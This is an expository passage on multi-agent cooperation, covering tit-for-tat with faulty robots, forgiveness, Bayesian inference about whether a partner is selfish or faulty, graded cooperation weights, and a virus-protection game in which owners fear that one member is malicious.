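In a Markov game there may be no single move to copy, so Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, gave agents two learned policies. As Baumann describes it, an agent follows the cooperative policy while its partner's actions fit that policy, and switches to the defecting one when they don't. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's later version, the agent looks at its own rewards instead, which is useful if it can't see what its partner does. Work from February 2026 lets agents infer in context what kind of co-player they face, based on the current game so far.

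A selfish partner now has a reason to cooperate, as long as it expects to meet the agent again and can connect its own defection with the agent's response. Against tit-for-tat, a partner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while one that always cooperates earns 3 in every round.

A fault can look like defection. Suppose two robots play tit-for-tat and each has a 5% chance of failing whenever it tries to cooperate. One failure starts a round of retaliation, and eventually another failure leaves both robots defecting at once. Each then keeps copying the other's defection, so both get a payoff of 1 in every later round, even though neither failure was deliberate.

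Forgiveness helps. If a robot cooperates with probability g after its partner defects, and attempts to cooperate fail with probability ε, the robots' long-run rate of cooperation is

(1 − ε)g / (ε + g − εg).

With ε = 0.05, this is 66% for g = 0.1 and 85% for g = 0.3. Two agents with a fixed w of 0.8 would cooperate 95% of the time, because they ignore each other's failures.

A designer can't just raise g to match this, because too much forgiveness invites exploitation. A selfish partner gains 2 by defecting once. If it then resumes cooperating, it loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − g. The partner therefore benefits from occasional defection when g exceeds one third. Conditional cooperation is safer with selfish partners, while a fixed high weight is better with partners that try to cooperate but sometimes fail.

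### Telling a fault from selfishness

An agent could avoid this trade-off if it knew why its partner had failed to cooperate. Baumann proposes that an agent start with a probability for each weight its partner might have and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action. The same method works with faults if the agent includes them among the possibilities.

Suppose robot 1 starts with a 10% probability that robot 2 is selfish and never turns up for joint tasks, and a 90% probability that it is cooperative but misses 20% of them. After one missed task, the probability that robot 2 is selfish rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 36%. After two missed tasks in a row it is 74%, and after three it is 93%. Robot 1 can therefore tolerate the first absence and still respond quickly to a partner that never turns up.

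If robot 1 had assumed that cooperative partners never fail, a single absence would have made it certain that robot 2 was selfish. Even when it allows for faults, the method can't distinguish a selfish partner from one with a permanently flat battery, because neither ever turns up. The distinction hardly matters for the joint task, since robot 1 should leave either way, but it matters after a repair, when a robot that had only broken down will cooperate again and a selfish one won't.

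Baumann's other method, which estimates the partner's weight from the agent's own rewards, is riskier when faults are common. A broken conveyor belt also lowers robot 1's rewards, and robot 1 might respond by helping its partner less.

Even a careful estimate relies on an assumption about which partners are possible, as Loftin and Oliehoek's result implies.

### Failing gracefully

Baumann also makes a case for partial cooperation that doesn't rely on a fixed weight. Full cooperation often breaks down because agents have different ideas of what is fair or different beliefs about their situation. He argues that agents should then preserve as much cooperation as they can. He compares this to laws, which forbid especially harmful acts but don't require people to help each other as much as possible.

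This can work well because agents that cooperate less drop the least valuable favours first. Suppose each of two robots can do four favours for the other. Each favour lowers the helper's payoff by 1, and the four favours raise the recipient's payoff by 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 and 4. If both robots have w = 1, they do all the favours and each ends up with 9.2 − 4 = 5.2. At w = 0.5, they do only the favours worth more than 2, and each gets 6.5 − 2 = 4.5, which is 87% of the full benefit. An agent that can only cooperate fully or defect fully would lose all of the benefit if it decided that its partner was not doing enough.

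If robot 1 has w = 1 and robot 2 has w = 0.5, robot 1 does all four favours and gets two in return, so it ends up with 2.5 and its partner with 7.2. If robot 1 instead matches its partner's weight, as in Baumann's gradual version of tit-for-tat, both get 4.5. The total falls only slightly, from 9.7 to 9, but robot 2 no longer profits from holding back, and cooperation remains easy to restore.

Baumann contrasts this with a "grim trigger", which ends cooperation permanently after one defection. With faulty partners, this rule would eventually end cooperation with every robot, since they all fail at some point.

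Gradual responses also have a weakness if agents misjudge each other. If both robots match the weight they see in their partner but always estimate it 10% too low, their weights shrink by a tenth every round and fall below half their original level after seven rounds. Baumann suggests adding a small bonus to each estimate, which stops the decline. With a bonus of 0.05, the weights settle at 0.5, and with 0.1 they can stay at 1. The right bonus depends on how large the errors are.

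His argument also assumes that the total reward rises whenever either agent puts more weight on the other. He leaves the proof for later, but the assumption doesn't always hold. In the congestion games, a higher w can trap agents on the long routes.

### Malicious members of a selfish group

Selfish agents can become more helpful if they fear that someone in their group is malicious. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) showed this with a game about computer viruses. Each computer owner in a network decides whether to pay for protection. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to all unprotected neighbours. Protection also helps others by blocking the virus's path, but selfish owners ignore this benefit, so too few pay. A malicious owner pretends to have protection and lets the virus through.

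In an example with nine computers in a line, protection costs 1 and an infection costs 1.8. An unprotected computer in an unbroken group of k unprotected ones has a k/9 chance of infection, so its expected cost is 0.2k. In one equilibrium, only the middle computer has protection. The other eight form two groups of four, and each computer has an expected cost of 0.8, which is less than the cost of protection. The total expected cost is 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4.

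Suppose every owner fears that one of the protected computers is a fake and plans for the worst. If the middle computer were the fake, the virus could reach all nine, and each owner would face a cost of 1.8, so more of them pay for protection. In one new equilibrium, the third, fifth and seventh computers have protection, and the total cost is 5 if none of the three is a fake. If one is, the total is at most 6.2, which is still less than before the owners feared a fake.

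This improvement depends on the owners being very risk-averse and knowing that a member may be malicious. If they don't suspect anything, such a member lets the virus spread further and makes the group worse off.

All the owners here have w = 0, and their caution comes from what they believe about each other. This caution helps the group because the safe choice also protects the neighbours. At the joint task, a selfish robot with the same fear would go off to its private chore and leave its partner waiting.
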